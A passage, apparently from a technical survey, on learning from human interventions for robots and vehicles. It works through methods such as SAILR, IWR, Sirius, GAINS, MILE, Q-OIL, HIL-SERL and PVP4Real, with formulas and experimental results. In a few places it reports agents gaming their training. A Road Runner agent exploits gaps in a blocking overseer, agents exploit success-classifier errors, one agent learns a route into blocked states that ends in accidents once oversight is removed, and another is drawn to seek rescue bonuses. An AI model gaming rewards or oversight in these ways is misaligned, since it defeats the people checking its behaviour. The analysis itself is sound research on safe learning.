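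The experiments covered driving in MetaDrive and robot-arm tasks in the simulator Robosuite, with real people as experts in some and neural networks in others. Policies trained with predicted preferences learned in fewer steps than those trained with PVP in three environments and needed fewer demonstrations. The method changes both what the human sees and how the agent learns, so that comparison alone cannot show how much each change contributed.

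### Following the human only where the human is consistent

All three methods assume that the human's action is better than the agent's, which was often untrue in the *Q-OIL* experiment. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) use consistency to decide in which states the human's actions are worth copying.

They recorded 20 demonstrations of a robot hanging up a decorative Chinese knot. People moved in much the same way when picking up the knot, but their actions varied widely where the task required precision. The researchers interpret this variation as a sign that the human does not know the best action. Their algorithm, SiLRI, learns from a task reward and maximises the expected return subject to a constraint in every state:

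‖π(s) − h(s)‖ ≤ κ · sd(s).

Here π(s) is the robot's action and h(s) is the average human action that a separate network predicts for the state. The same network estimates sd(s), the spread of the human's actions, and the constant κ sets how tight the constraint is.

In the cone example, the takeover would add data for estimating h(s) and sd(s). Suppose people in that position steer at −0.3 on average, with a spread of 0.05. If κ is 1, the agent's steering must stay between −0.35 and −0.25. If the spread is 0.3 instead, the steering can be anywhere between −0.6 and 0, and the Q-function determines the choice within that range.

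SiLRI enforces the constraint through a Lagrange multiplier λ(s), a weight that it learns for each state. The policy minimises

−(expected return) + λ(s) · [‖π(s) − h(s)‖ − κ · sd(s)].

The imitation weight λ(s) rises when the agent strays outside the permitted range and falls towards zero when it is well inside, so that the agent then learns mainly from the reward. A fixed weight would have to suit both the easy and the difficult parts of a task.

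The approach depends on consistent human actions being good ones. A driver who always brakes too late is consistent, so SiLRI would hold the agent close to that habit. Good but inconsistent actions are less harmful. If half of the drivers pass the cone on the left and half on the right, the average points straight at the cone, but the large spread loosens the constraint enough for the agent to choose a side using the Q-function. The estimates are also less reliable in states that only the robot has visited, because the network learned them from human data alone.

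Human operators supervised SiLRI on two kinds of physical robot. The reward was 10 for success and −0.05 for every other step. The robots reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed, saving 18 minutes. SiLRI also reached 100% success on long tasks where other reinforcement-learning methods struggled. Unlike the driving studies, these results do not show how many accidents the human prevented.

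### Blocking an action by comparison with a backup policy

When a person decides on every takeover, it is hard to prove much about the result, because nobody can write down the person's rule. SAILR, the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021), replaces the person with a formula. It aims to produce an agent that remains safe after the overseer is removed.

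SAILR needs a backup policy, such as braking to a halt. This policy has to be safe from the usual starting positions, but need not be any good at the task. SAILR also needs an estimate Q̄(s, a) of the probability of an accident if the agent takes action a and the backup policy then takes control, with later accidents discounted. It blocks an action when

Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, backup) > η.

The left side, called the advantage, here measures how much more dangerous the agent's action is than handing control to the backup policy immediately. The threshold η sets how much extra danger SAILR allows.

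Suppose the car approaching the cone has a 30% chance of an accident if the agent accelerates for one more step and a 5% chance if the backup policy brakes now. The difference is 25 percentage points, so SAILR blocks the action if η is 10%. If the car is already sliding out of control, both probabilities may be 90%. The difference is then zero, and SAILR lets the agent act. A rule that blocked every action with a high accident probability would, in this case, give control to a backup policy that could not help.

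After a block, the backup policy steers the system to safety, but the steps it takes don't enter the agent's training data. The agent's record ends at the blocked action with an intervention penalty, and all later rewards are zero. For the cone, the record would contain the state, the action (0, 0.5), the penalty and the end of the episode. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can train on such records.

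Like any stop, a block could act as a reward for an agent that expected further losses. Wagener and colleagues avoid this in their theory by assuming that every ordinary reward lies between 0 and 1, so being blocked always reduces the agent's total reward by at least the penalty.

### What the guarantees assume

With a penalty of size R, the theory compares the trained policy with any other policy, π*, including the best safe one. If the trained policy falls short of the best possible score on the modified records by ε, then after the overseer has gone

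V(π*) − V(trained) ≤ (R + 1/(1 − γ)) · P + ε,

accident probability ≤ accident probability with blocking + ε/R.

P is the discounted probability that SAILR would block π* at some point. The first line therefore gives the reward lost by training safely. If the best route to a high reward passes through states that SAILR blocks, the agent will not learn that route.

The guarantees depend on several assumptions. The designers must know which states are unsafe, an accident must end any chance of further reward, and the learning algorithm must find a nearly optimal policy. The accident estimates must be cautious, or nearly so. In every state where SAILR blocks an action, it must allow at least one other. The advantage rule satisfies this last condition whenever η is zero or more, because it always allows the action with the lowest estimated danger.

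Wagener and colleagues show why the last condition matters. In their example, an agent can either stay where it is for no reward or collect 1 point by entering a state in which the overseer blocks every action. With a penalty of 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the risky route is worth 1 − 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.5 points, so the agent learns to take it. Once the overseer is gone, the same route leads to an accident. A larger penalty solves this example, but a longer path to the block would discount the penalty more and require a still larger one.

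In practice, the safety guarantee can be too weak to rule out any accident rate. The upper bound on the accident probability with blocking includes the term (σ + η)/(1 − γ), where σ measures how far the accident estimates fall short of being cautious. In one experiment, η was 0.2 and γ was 0.99, so this term was at least 20. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the safety of those agents has to be judged from the tests alone.

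### The half-cheetah and the size of the penalty

The half-cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for its forward speed. Wagener and colleagues required one part of its body to stay between heights of 0.4 and 1, and tested two overseers. The first was a simple heuristic that predicted the height one step ahead and ended the episode if that height would fall outside a slightly narrower range. The second used a model of the runner to plan 16 steps ahead.

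In training, both versions of SAILR broke the height rule orders of magnitude less often than methods that treat safety as a constraint to learn. Their returns after training were comparable to those of a leading constraint-learning method. But only the agents trained with the planning overseer were consistently safe on their own. Agents trained with the heuristic were consistently unsafe without it, even though it had allowed no violations in training. Wagener and colleagues think the heuristic probably blocked every available action in some states, as in their two-route example. Its warning may have come too late for any safe action to remain, as with the slow-braking puck under HIRL.

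They then varied the penalty for both overseers. Larger penalties made the deployed agents safer but lowered their returns. They also made the agents safe earlier in training. The tradeoff between safety and return is consistent with the two formulas above. If ε is 0.5, a penalty of 1 allows an extra accident probability of up to 50%, while a penalty of 10 allows up to 5%. The larger penalty also raises the limit on lost return, and the increase is greater the more often SAILR would block a good policy.

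A large penalty is a poor substitute for an overseer that looks far enough ahead. The heuristic in the main experiment used a range of 0.4 to 0.9 so that it would intervene before the runner reached the upper limit. Wagener and colleagues expect that with the full range, the penalty would have to be large enough to destabilize learning. Even then, the runner might reach positions from which every action leads to a block.

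## What do data collected through interventions leave out or distort?

HG-DAgger, RLIF, PVP and the other methods all learn from data that depend on when an overseer takes over. That choice determines which situations get a human label, which mistakes run their course and which outcomes nobody sees, so the data have selection bias. They over-represent recoveries, make the start of a mistake look approved, omit the crashes that the overseer prevented, and go out of date as the agent improves.

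### Training in some states, driving in others

Suppose a car learns by copying the human during takeovers. Let d_team(s) be the share of training time that the car spends in state s while the human and the policy share the driving, and let g(s) be the probability that the human has control in that state. The share of human labels that come from s is then

p(s) = g(s) · d_team(s) / G,

where G is the human's overall share of the driving. After training, the car drives alone and visits states with frequencies d_π(s), which depend on its own policy π. Training minimises the average error under p, but the car's performance depends on the average error under d_π.

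In an invented example, 80% of the labels come from the edge of the road and 20% from the middle of the lane. The trained policy makes errors on 1% of steps at the edge and 10% in the middle, so its average error on the training data is 2.8%. When the car drives on its own, it spends 98% of its time in the middle, so its error rate is 9.8%.

In principle, multiplying each label's weight by d_π(s)/p(s) corrects the mismatch. Here the weights would be 4.9 for the middle and 0.025 for the edge. But nobody knows d_π in advance, because changing the weights changes the policy and the states it visits. Weighting also can't correct for states where p(s) is zero, because they have no labels.

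*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem, known as covariate shift, for policies cloned from demonstrations. Its example is a car that learns to brake at a yellow light. In the recordings, a driver who is braking nearly always keeps braking, so the policy learns to repeat its last action. A mistaken touch of the brake then leads to more braking, and the car ends up in states the driver never visited.

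Their bound for a cloned policy is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + min(TCuε, T²ε).

As in DAgger's bound, T is the length of the episode and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost. Here ε is the error rate on the expert's states, and the new term C is the largest ratio between how often the learner visits a state and how often the expert does. With T = 100, ε = 0.001, u = 2 and C = 5, the extra cost is at most 1, compared with 10 under the quadratic bound. Once C reaches 50, the two bounds are equal, and the expert's coverage of the learner's states no longer improves the guarantee.

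Spencer and colleagues show that if C is finite, a simulator can make up for the missing expert. The simulator shows which states the learner visits, and training can then reweight the stored demonstrations so that the cost grows only linearly with T. C is infinite if the learner reaches states that the expert never visits. In that case, a learner that cannot copy the expert perfectly needs new labels for those states.

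Spencer and colleagues speculate that a finite C is fairly common in practice. A finite C seems less likely when the data come from a cautious overseer, who takes over early to keep the car out of dangerous states. The car can still reach those states once it drives alone.

### Recoveries without ordinary driving

HG-DAgger discards the robot's own steps, so its takeover data teach recovery but not ordinary driving. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out that retraining without those steps can also change the robot's behaviour so much that it makes new mistakes in places where nobody has corrected it.

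Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) keeps all the steps but gives the human's steps and the robot's steps equal total weight. If 500 of 10,000 steps are human, they make up 5% of the data but should count for 50%, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.05, or 10. Each of the robot's 9,500 steps gets 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, so a human step counts 19 times as much as a robot step. The human steps teach the robot to get through difficult moments, while the robot's own steps keep it close to its earlier behaviour, so that it still reaches the places where corrections are available.

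Mandlekar and colleagues tested IWR on two simulated robot-arm tasks, threading a rod through a ring and loading a coffee machine. Operators watched over the internet and took control by moving a smartphone. Each operator started with 30 demonstrations and supervised three rounds of training. For comparison, operators also recorded more full demonstrations, with about as many human-controlled steps as in the takeovers.

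| Training data and weights | Threading, one operator | Coffee machine, three operators |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Extra full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger, human steps only | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| All steps, equal weight per step | 74.7% | Not reported |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

These figures come from the best saved version of each policy, which probably inflates all of them. The methods also gathered different data, because each round's policy affected the data gathered in the next. The researchers therefore retrained every method on the same final threading datasets. Keeping the robot's steps then added 3 to 5 percentage points to HG-DAgger's result, and balancing the two groups added another 1 to 10.

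The robot's own steps are worth keeping only if it performs reasonably well. The initial policies here succeeded in more than half of their attempts, whereas Smith and colleagues found that keeping unassisted stretches harmed robots that performed poorly on their own.

Reweighting cannot add situations that are missing from the record. If none of the 500 human steps took place on ice, the car cannot learn to drive on ice from them, whatever their weight. Giving those steps a weight of 10 also does not make them equivalent to 5,000 independent steps, and it magnifies the human's mistakes along with the good corrections. The Blocker that failed in a corner of the Road Runner screen probably also lacked the examples it needed.

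### Mistakes that look approved

People need time to notice a mistake. If a car makes 10 decisions a second and its overseer takes 0.7 seconds to react, a mistake that starts at step 100 leads to a takeover at step 107. The record then shows seven bad steps without intervention, and an algorithm that treats a lack of intervention as approval will learn to repeat them. Over 20 takeovers, this produces 140 misleading steps. They are a small share of a 9,500-step record, but they are concentrated where the car most needs to change its behavior.

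In *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022), the operator took about two seconds, or 15 robot actions, to react, so the system, Sirius, gives the 15 steps before each takeover a weight of zero. Sirius also keeps the original share of full demonstrations, which IWR reduces. If the 10,000 steps include 1,000 from demonstrations and 20 takeovers, the weights are as follows.

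| Kind of step | Number | Weight under IWR | Weight under Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control during a takeover | 500 | 10 | 10 |
| Full demonstration | 1,000 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Robot, last 15 steps before a takeover | 300 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Robot, all other steps | 8,200 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Liu and colleagues compared Sirius with IWR and other methods on two simulated and two real tasks, including fitting gears onto shafts and packing coffee pods. They report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than the best earlier methods. The real-robot results come from one training run per method and 32 test attempts.

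In the simulated tasks, restoring the weight of the steps before takeovers lowered the success rate. Performance was best when takeovers made up half of the total weight. The robot made too little use of the corrections when the takeovers' share was smaller, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the training data lacked variety when it was larger.

A fixed window of 15 steps relies on stable reaction times. Zhang and colleagues, who developed GAINS, tested this by having two operators watch 100 videos of failed robot attempts, five times each, and mark when they would intervene. The videos were the same each time, but for both operators, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by over 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds. Because the study had only two operators and used recordings, it cannot show how much timing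 varies among operators in general or during live control.

### How GAINS handles inconsistent overseers

If an overseer sometimes interrupts an action and sometimes allows it, the same action in the same state leads to different returns. An ordinary Q-function averages them. GAINS instead estimates the distribution of returns, using two networks that each output 25 quantiles, from the worst plausible outcome to the best. During training it discards the highest estimates.

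When the robot explores, it samples several actions from its policy and chooses the one with the highest average over the lower quantiles. Suppose the quantile estimates are −1, 3, 8 and 10 for a bold action and 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5 for a careful one. The bold action has the higher overall average, 5 compared with 4.75, but the robot chooses the careful action because its lower two estimates average 4.25, compared with only 1 for the bold action.

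Zhang and colleagues tested GAINS on four simulated tasks: picking up a cube, opening a cabinet, arranging boxes and straightening a rope. GAINS succeeded 94% of the time at arranging boxes, which they report as an improvement of 44% over RLIF, 67% over HIL-SERL and 75% over Sirius. They added success rewards and safety penalties to RLIF to make the comparison fairer. On the cube and cabinet tasks, a method that partly imitates the corrections had a similarly high success rate to GAINS.

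The simulated comparison favours GAINS in one respect. People decided when to intervene, but trained policies supplied the corrections. For the box and rope tasks, the researchers had trained those policies with GAINS itself, and these were the two tasks on which GAINS clearly outperformed the other methods.

In trials on real robots with human corrections, GAINS learned to pick up a spoon and insert a USB plug with over 90% success in 35 to 60 minutes. RLIF did poorly with the plug, perhaps because the operator could not see the insertion well enough to intervene in time.

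Tests that removed parts of GAINS on the box task show that its advantage did not come only from handling uncertain timing. Without cautious exploration, the success rate fell by 13.4% and the robot committed 28 more safety violations on average. Without an adjustment that lets the networks learn faster from the large success reward, the success rate fell by 30.7%. The researchers did not vary how consistent the overseers were, so the tests do not directly measure how well GAINS handles inconsistency.

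### Modelling the decision to intervene

Instead of discarding doubtful steps, an algorithm can learn why people intervene. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, assume that people compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and take over if the difference is worth the effort:

P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c).

Here a_h is the human's action, a_r is the action the human expects from the robot, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. In the paper's example, a robot arm moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. Suppose the human's action is worth 2 points more than the expected one if the jar is glass and 0.5 points more if it is plastic. With c = 1, the probability of a takeover is 84% for the glass jar and 31% for the plastic one.

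MILE does not require these values. It assumes that people choose better actions more often, in a form that lets it replace differences in value with differences in log probability. It then trains two networks together, one for the robot's policy and one for what the human expects the robot to do. Together they have to predict when the human took over, and the policy also has to match what the human did. A step without a takeover therefore suggests only that the expected action was not bad enough to be worth correcting, which is a weaker and more realistic interpretation than full approval.

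In four simulated tasks with 15 supervised episodes each, MILE did best or tied for best against HG-DAgger, RLIF, IWR and Sirius. But the simulated overseers intervened according to the same formula that MILE assumes, so a trial with a real person is more informative. In that trial, a robot arm that initially could not fit an octagonal block through a hole succeeded in 80% of attempts after four rounds of three supervised episodes. The imitation methods used for comparison barely improved.

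Korkmaz and Bıyık also asked ten people to supervise the robot. MILE predicted their takeovers better than both an ordinary neural network classifier and a rule that always predicted no takeover. However, its formula uses only the current state, and the researchers acknowledge that people may wait to see whether a robot recovers before taking over.

The eight-person study in *Q-OIL* suggests that such waiting matters. The value of the robot's proposed action, relative to the best one, was nearly the same at takeovers as at other times. What distinguished takeovers was that the robot had stopped making progress over the preceding steps. The researchers compared three ways of predicting takeovers on data they had set aside:

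| Predictor | Share of predicted takeovers that were real | Share of real takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the observed rate | 8% | 8% |
| Poor current action | 11% | 45% |
| Little recent progress | 18% | 61% |

Recent progress was the best predictor, but more than four in five of its predictions were wrong. The test of whether the current action was poor resembled the simulated overseer in RLIF. The table does not include MILE.

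The choice of simulated overseer can also change which algorithm appears best. The researchers ranked six algorithms by their success with four real people on two simulated tasks. Simulated overseers that reacted to stalled progress produced the same ranking, but the other two kinds did not. Results such as RLIF's, which came largely from overseers that judged single actions, may therefore be a poor guide to performance with real people.

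### Crashes that nobody saw

When an overseer intervenes to prevent a crash, the data include only the intervention, so nobody knows whether the agent would have crashed or how bad the crash would have been. This is called censoring, by analogy with medical studies in which some patients leave before their outcome is known.

Suppose a robot succeeds in all 100 supervised attempts, but a person takes over in 30 of them. The robot completed 70 without help, so its success rate without help could be anywhere from 70% to 100%, and these records can't narrow that range without further assumptions. In their real-robot trials, Zhang and colleagues count every attempt with a takeover as a failure, which would give 70% in this example. This avoids crediting the robot for human help, but it understates the robot's ability if some takeovers were unnecessary.

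Censoring also affects learning from reward. In the data that Liu and colleagues collected, the human and the robot together succeeded in every attempt, so even a state in which the robot was about to fail appeared to lead to success. They trained a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm on these data, with small rewards for human steps and small penalties for the steps before takeovers. It performed much worse than Sirius, which they think is because values are hard to learn from data that contain only successes.

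When a human intervenes, the data don't show what would have happened otherwise, so an intervention penalty is a guess at how bad the outcome would have been. RLIF's penalty of −1 treats a narrowly avoided collision and a stalled robot arm as equally bad, although only the collision would have done damage. Checking the guess requires seeing what happens without a rescue, which is usually acceptable only in a simulator or where failures do little harm.

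### Corrections that go out of date

As the robot improves, takeovers become rarer. In *ARMADA* (2025), a system that detects robots' failures and lets people share control of several robots, the intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 points with Sirius. ARMADA's rate started higher, so it had more room to fall.

The few new takeovers are then mixed with many old ones, which correct mistakes the robot may no longer make. Suppose three rounds produce 500, 200 and 50 human steps. If human steps get half of the total weight, as in IWR and Sirius, the newest 50 get only about 3% of the total, even though they best reflect the current policy's weaknesses.

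Discarding old data may not solve this, however. Liu and colleagues limited Sirius to 500 recorded attempts, about 15% of all its data for one simulated task and 30% for another, and compared several rules for choosing which to delete. Deleting the attempts with the fewest interventions first worked better than deleting either the oldest or the newest first. It was the only rule that matched or exceeded the results of keeping everything, and it also halved the training time needed to reach 90% success. Old corrections may stay useful because they cover a wide range of difficult situations, and because a network can lose the ability to handle a mistake it no longer makes.

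Collecting corrections over several rounds matters more when a task can go wrong in many ways. Mandlekar and colleagues had an operator collect all the corrections in one round instead of three. This made no significant difference to success at threading, but it lowered success with the coffee machine, which has more difficult stages, by about 7%.

### Corrections as hints about where to explore

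A robot can also fill gaps in the data by trying actions that nobody has demonstrated. Q-OIL uses human corrections to suggest where the robot should try them. Its designers had found that the corrections were often poor. They estimated that reaching the goal would take, on average, 3.16 times as many steps after a person's corrective action as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for actions in full demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal.

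Q-OIL therefore rewards human steps but lets the task reward decide whether they were worthwhile. It trains two Q-functions with the targets

Q_task: r + γQ_task(s′, a′)

Q_opt: r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′).

The bonus b applies only to steps under human control, and a′ is the policy's next action. The policy maximises the optimistic estimate Q_opt and also imitates the human slightly. This makes it more likely to try what the human did, and the task reward then shows whether something else works better.

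The second Q-function is there to prevent the agent from seeking rescue. Suppose b is 0.5, γ is 0.99 and a takeover lasts 20 steps. With a single Q-function, the bonuses would add about 9.1 points to the value at the start of the takeover and about 9 to the value of the robot's mistake just before it. The agent in Peng and colleagues' preliminary experiment had the same incentive to seek rescue. In Q-OIL, each human step gains only 0.5 and the mistake before the takeover gains nothing, because the future part of both targets comes from Q_task.

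Tests in simulation support this design. As the researchers raised the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5, success stayed stable with two Q-functions but fell with one.

The researchers are only partly right to argue that the bonus fades on its own as takeovers become rare and human steps make up less of the data. If the network could store an exact value for every action, a human action would keep its bonus however seldom it came up in training. The bonus therefore has to be small enough not to outweigh real differences between actions.

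On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL achieved success rates 10–50% higher than the methods it was compared with, and needed almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all the training. The researchers then used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained model that controlled two arms, and compared it with a method that combines reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections:

| Task and measure | Q-OIL | Reinforcement learning with imitation |
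|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack pocket, success | 50% | 0% |
| Same task, training steps under human control | 18.1% | 25.2% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube, success | 70% | 30% |
| Same task, training steps under human control | 10.7% | 23.8% |

The bottle results come from 30 test attempts and the coffee results from only 10. In simulation, Q-OIL's lead was greatest when the corrections were poor, and HG-DAgger was competitive when they were perfect.

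## What has intervention-based training achieved on real robots and vehicles?

Much of the evidence comes from simulators, or from real robots that practised a short task for an hour or less. Researchers have also trained a car on a road, robot arms that assemble electronics and furniture, and mobile robots that move around people. Some of these machines succeed in every test, but how much human takeovers contributed to that success varies widely between tasks.

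### A car that learned from being stopped

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a small electric car to follow a lane. The policy started from random settings and controlled steering and speed using one forward-facing camera. When the car left its lane and could no longer recover, a safety driver inside took control, which ended the episode, and then returned the car to the centre of the lane for the next one.

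The software learned from a reward equal to the car's forward speed at each step, not from how the driver steered. Every takeover made it miss the reward it could have earned by driving farther, so the researchers did not need a separate intervention penalty.

The driver sometimes took over for reasons other than bad driving, such as when someone else wanted to use the road. The driver could then cancel the episode, and the software would restore the policy to its state before the episode. Otherwise, training would have punished the agent for stops it had not caused.

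The best version compressed each camera image into a short list of numbers before choosing an action. It trained for 15 minutes and 11 episodes, then drove the whole 250-metre test road without a takeover. A version that used the raw image trained for 37 minutes and needed one takeover. A car that only drove straight needed 11 takeovers, so the road required steering. But these are the best runs of each version, on the road where the car had trained, at no more than 10 km/h.

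Kendall and colleagues point out two weaknesses of rewarding an agent for the distance it drives without a takeover. The agent may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in the UK, which cross oncoming traffic. The training signal also weakens as the agent improves. If a car needs a takeover only once every 10 kilometres, it has to drive 10 kilometres for each new example of a mistake.

### Demonstrations first, then takeovers

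The quadrotor experiment by Goecks and colleagues was simulated, but it tested a sequence that several later systems use on real robots. A person first demonstrates the whole task, then corrects the policy as it attempts the task. The quadrotor had to land within half a metre of the centre of a platform on top of a vehicle.

Four participants each trained policies by imitation learning in three ways: with demonstrations only, with takeovers only, and with demonstrations for the first half of the episodes and takeovers for the second. After 20 episodes, policies trained with the mixed approach landed the quadrotor successfully in 90% of 100 test runs on average, compared with 76% for demonstrations alone. The mixed approach also required 38% fewer human actions than demonstrations alone. At 10.5 actions per second, the human controlled the quadrotor for only about two and a half minutes.

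Takeovers alone gave the worst results because the policy started out random and the human had to correct almost everything it did. An ordinary reinforcement learner, rewarded only for a successful landing, failed to learn the task in 1,000 episodes. It learned an easier version, with a fixed rate of descent and heading, within about 500 episodes.

### How HIL-SERL uses human help

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, the system that Res-HIL, SiLRI and GAINS were compared against. HIL-SERL combines demonstrations and takeovers with a task reward, so the robot can improve on what the human shows it.

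The robot receives a positive reward when a classifier detects from camera images that the task is complete, and zero otherwise. To train the classifier, an operator steers the arm for about five minutes and records roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of everything else. The classifiers were usually more than 95% accurate on test images. An agent could exploit the remaining errors, as the Road Runner agent did with its Blocker, so the researchers sometimes collected extra examples of what the classifier got wrong.

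The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and reinforcement learning begins. The robot acts ten times a second while the operator watches, ready to take over with a 3D mouse. A controller underneath the policy limits the arm's force so random exploration does not break anything.

HIL-SERL keeps two replay buffers: a demonstration buffer, which starts with the operator's demonstrations, and a reinforcement-learning buffer. During training, steps under human control go into both, while the robot's own steps go only into the reinforcement-learning buffer. Each training batch draws equally from the two.

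This arrangement gives human actions a large and lasting influence. Suppose the second buffer contains 20,000 steps, of which 2,000 came from takeovers. Human actions make up all of the half-batch from the first buffer and a tenth of the half-batch from the second, or 55% of the full batch. The policy can still abandon a human habit once it finds something better, because the Q-function estimates whether each action leads to success.

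### Why long rescues can mislead the robot

The operators intervened often at first and less as the robot improved. Their interventions also changed from long, occasional takeovers to short corrections. By the end of training, the share of steps under human control had fallen to zero. Luo and colleagues plot this share over time but do not report how many minutes people controlled the robots in total.

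They advise operators against repeatedly making long takeovers that finish the task, because these inflate the Q-function's estimates and can make learning unstable, especially early in training. Suppose a robot tilts a memory card, and the human spends 40 steps straightening it and pushing it into its slot. With γ = 0.97 and a reward of 1, the success is worth about 0.30 at the start of the takeover. The Q-function may then give the tilted position a similar value, even though the robot could not have recovered from it alone.

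In principle, the learning rule avoids this error by valuing each state according to what the robot's own policy would do next. But early in training, the data include few of the robot's own attempts to recover, so the Q-function probably overrates them. The researchers found that the policy improved faster when the operator corrected a specific mistake and then let the robot explore. A short correction also lets the robot fail afterwards, which provides the missing data.

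### What HIL-SERL achieved

After training, HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each of 12 tasks. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours to learn, including pauses and resets. The researchers also trained an HG-DAgger policy for most tasks, using the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers. The table shows some of these comparisons.

| Task | HIL-SERL training | HG-DAgger success | HG-DAgger time per attempt | HIL-SERL time per attempt |
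|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip a cable into a holder | 1.25 hours | 95% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fit a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Hand an object from one arm to another | 2.5 hours | 79% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

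Discounting explains why the robot became faster than policies trained by imitation. At ten actions per second and γ = 0.97, a success after 4.8 seconds is worth about 0.23 at the start of the attempt, while one after 8.3 seconds is worth about 0.08. Imitation learning doesn't reward speed, so it reproduces the operator's hesitations.

The results are strong, but 100 successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Luo and colleagues report an average success rate of 49.7% for imitation, which includes two tasks where the comparison policy learned from demonstrations alone. These tasks were whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, movements that are hard for a human to correct midway. Without them, the imitation average is about 54%.

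The Jenga result is not evidence for interventions at all, because HIL-SERL learned that task from 30 demonstrations and its own practice. To measure what takeovers contributed elsewhere, the researchers trained HIL-SERL without them on three tasks, using 200 demonstrations to compensate:

| Training data | Memory card | Dashboard | Object flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or takeovers | 0% | 0% | 0% |
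| 200 demonstrations, no takeovers | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Takeovers raised the success rate from zero to 100% on the dashboard task, where two arms have to coordinate for up to 20 seconds. They did not raise the final success rate in object flipping, a short movement that the robot could practise by itself.

HIL-SERL's policies also coped with some disturbances. When someone forced the gripper open, for example, the robot picked the object up again. But Luo and colleagues did not vary the conditions extensively or test the robots in unstructured surroundings, and each task needed its own training. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises HIL-SERL and several of its successors for not explicitly dealing with changes in the camera images.

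Other groups have since run HIL-SERL on their own robots, usually as a baseline for a new method. HIL-SERL failed on the Res-HIL cable tasks in one such comparison. *ReF-HIL* (2026) adapts HIL-SERL's public code to a different set of five tasks on a UR5e robot arm. These comparisons show how well HIL-SERL transfers to new problems, but they do not repeat the original tasks. Developers of a new method also have less reason to tune HIL-SERL carefully than its own developers did.

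### Mobile robots trained in 15 minutes

In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) moved proxy value propagation from simulation to real robots. Their version, PVP4Real, adds a term that makes the policy imitate the human. It uses no task reward, prerecorded demonstrations or pretrained policy.

A four-wheeled delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor while avoiding obstacles and people, using colour and depth images. It also learned to follow a person across a car park, as did a four-legged robot. In the person-following task, a separate program located the person in the camera image.

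Each training run lasted 2,000 steps at five steps per second, which is about seven minutes of supervision, or less than 15 minutes including computer delays. The researchers compared PVP4Real with behaviour cloning trained on about 2,000 steps of human control. PVP4Real used no more human control than that, because the human drove for only part of each run. Each figure in the table comes from 20 attempts.

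| Robot and test | Behaviour cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot: drive straight along an empty corridor | 25% | 100% |
| Delivery robot: avoid fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Delivery robot: avoid a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Delivery robot: stop when a person suddenly appears | 60% | 100% |
| Delivery robot: follow a person who suddenly stops | 45% | 85% |
| Four-legged robot: follow a person who turns sharply | 0% | 100% |

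The sharp turn is the most interesting case because nobody made one during training. The person quickly leaves the camera's view, and the cloned policy had been trained on few examples of losing track of someone. Peng and colleagues think their policy did better because the human had taken over in such situations during training, so its data showed how to recover.

PVP and HG-DAgger were not trained on the real robots, so the table shows only the advantage over plain cloning. The robot failed two of its 20 attempts to pass a walking person, but the corridor tests counted both collisions and getting stuck as failures, so the success rate does not show whether it hit the person or got stuck.

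### Corrections for a large robot model

HIL-SERL and PVP4Real train a small network for each task. *π∗₀.₆* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applies corrections to a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. The robotics company Physical Intelligence first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations by many kinds of robots. It then improved the model with a method called RECAP, which repeats three steps for each new task.

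First, the robot attempts the task, people label each attempt as a success or failure, and experts may take over to correct mistakes. Second, a separate network learns from all the data so far to estimate how much longer the task will take. Third, the software uses those estimates to mark actions as better or worse than expected, and trains the model with these marks as an extra input. When the robot later works alone, the model receives the "better" mark and produces the kind of action it has learned to associate with that mark.

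To see how the marks arise, suppose a task may take at most 1,000 steps and the network estimates that 500 remain, which it expresses as −0.50. If everything goes as expected, the estimate 50 steps later will be −0.45. The advantage of the robot's action is the new estimate minus the old one, minus 0.05 for the steps used. If the new estimate is −0.40, the advantage is +0.05, and the action was better than expected. If the robot drops a cup and the estimate falls to −0.60, the advantage is −0.15.

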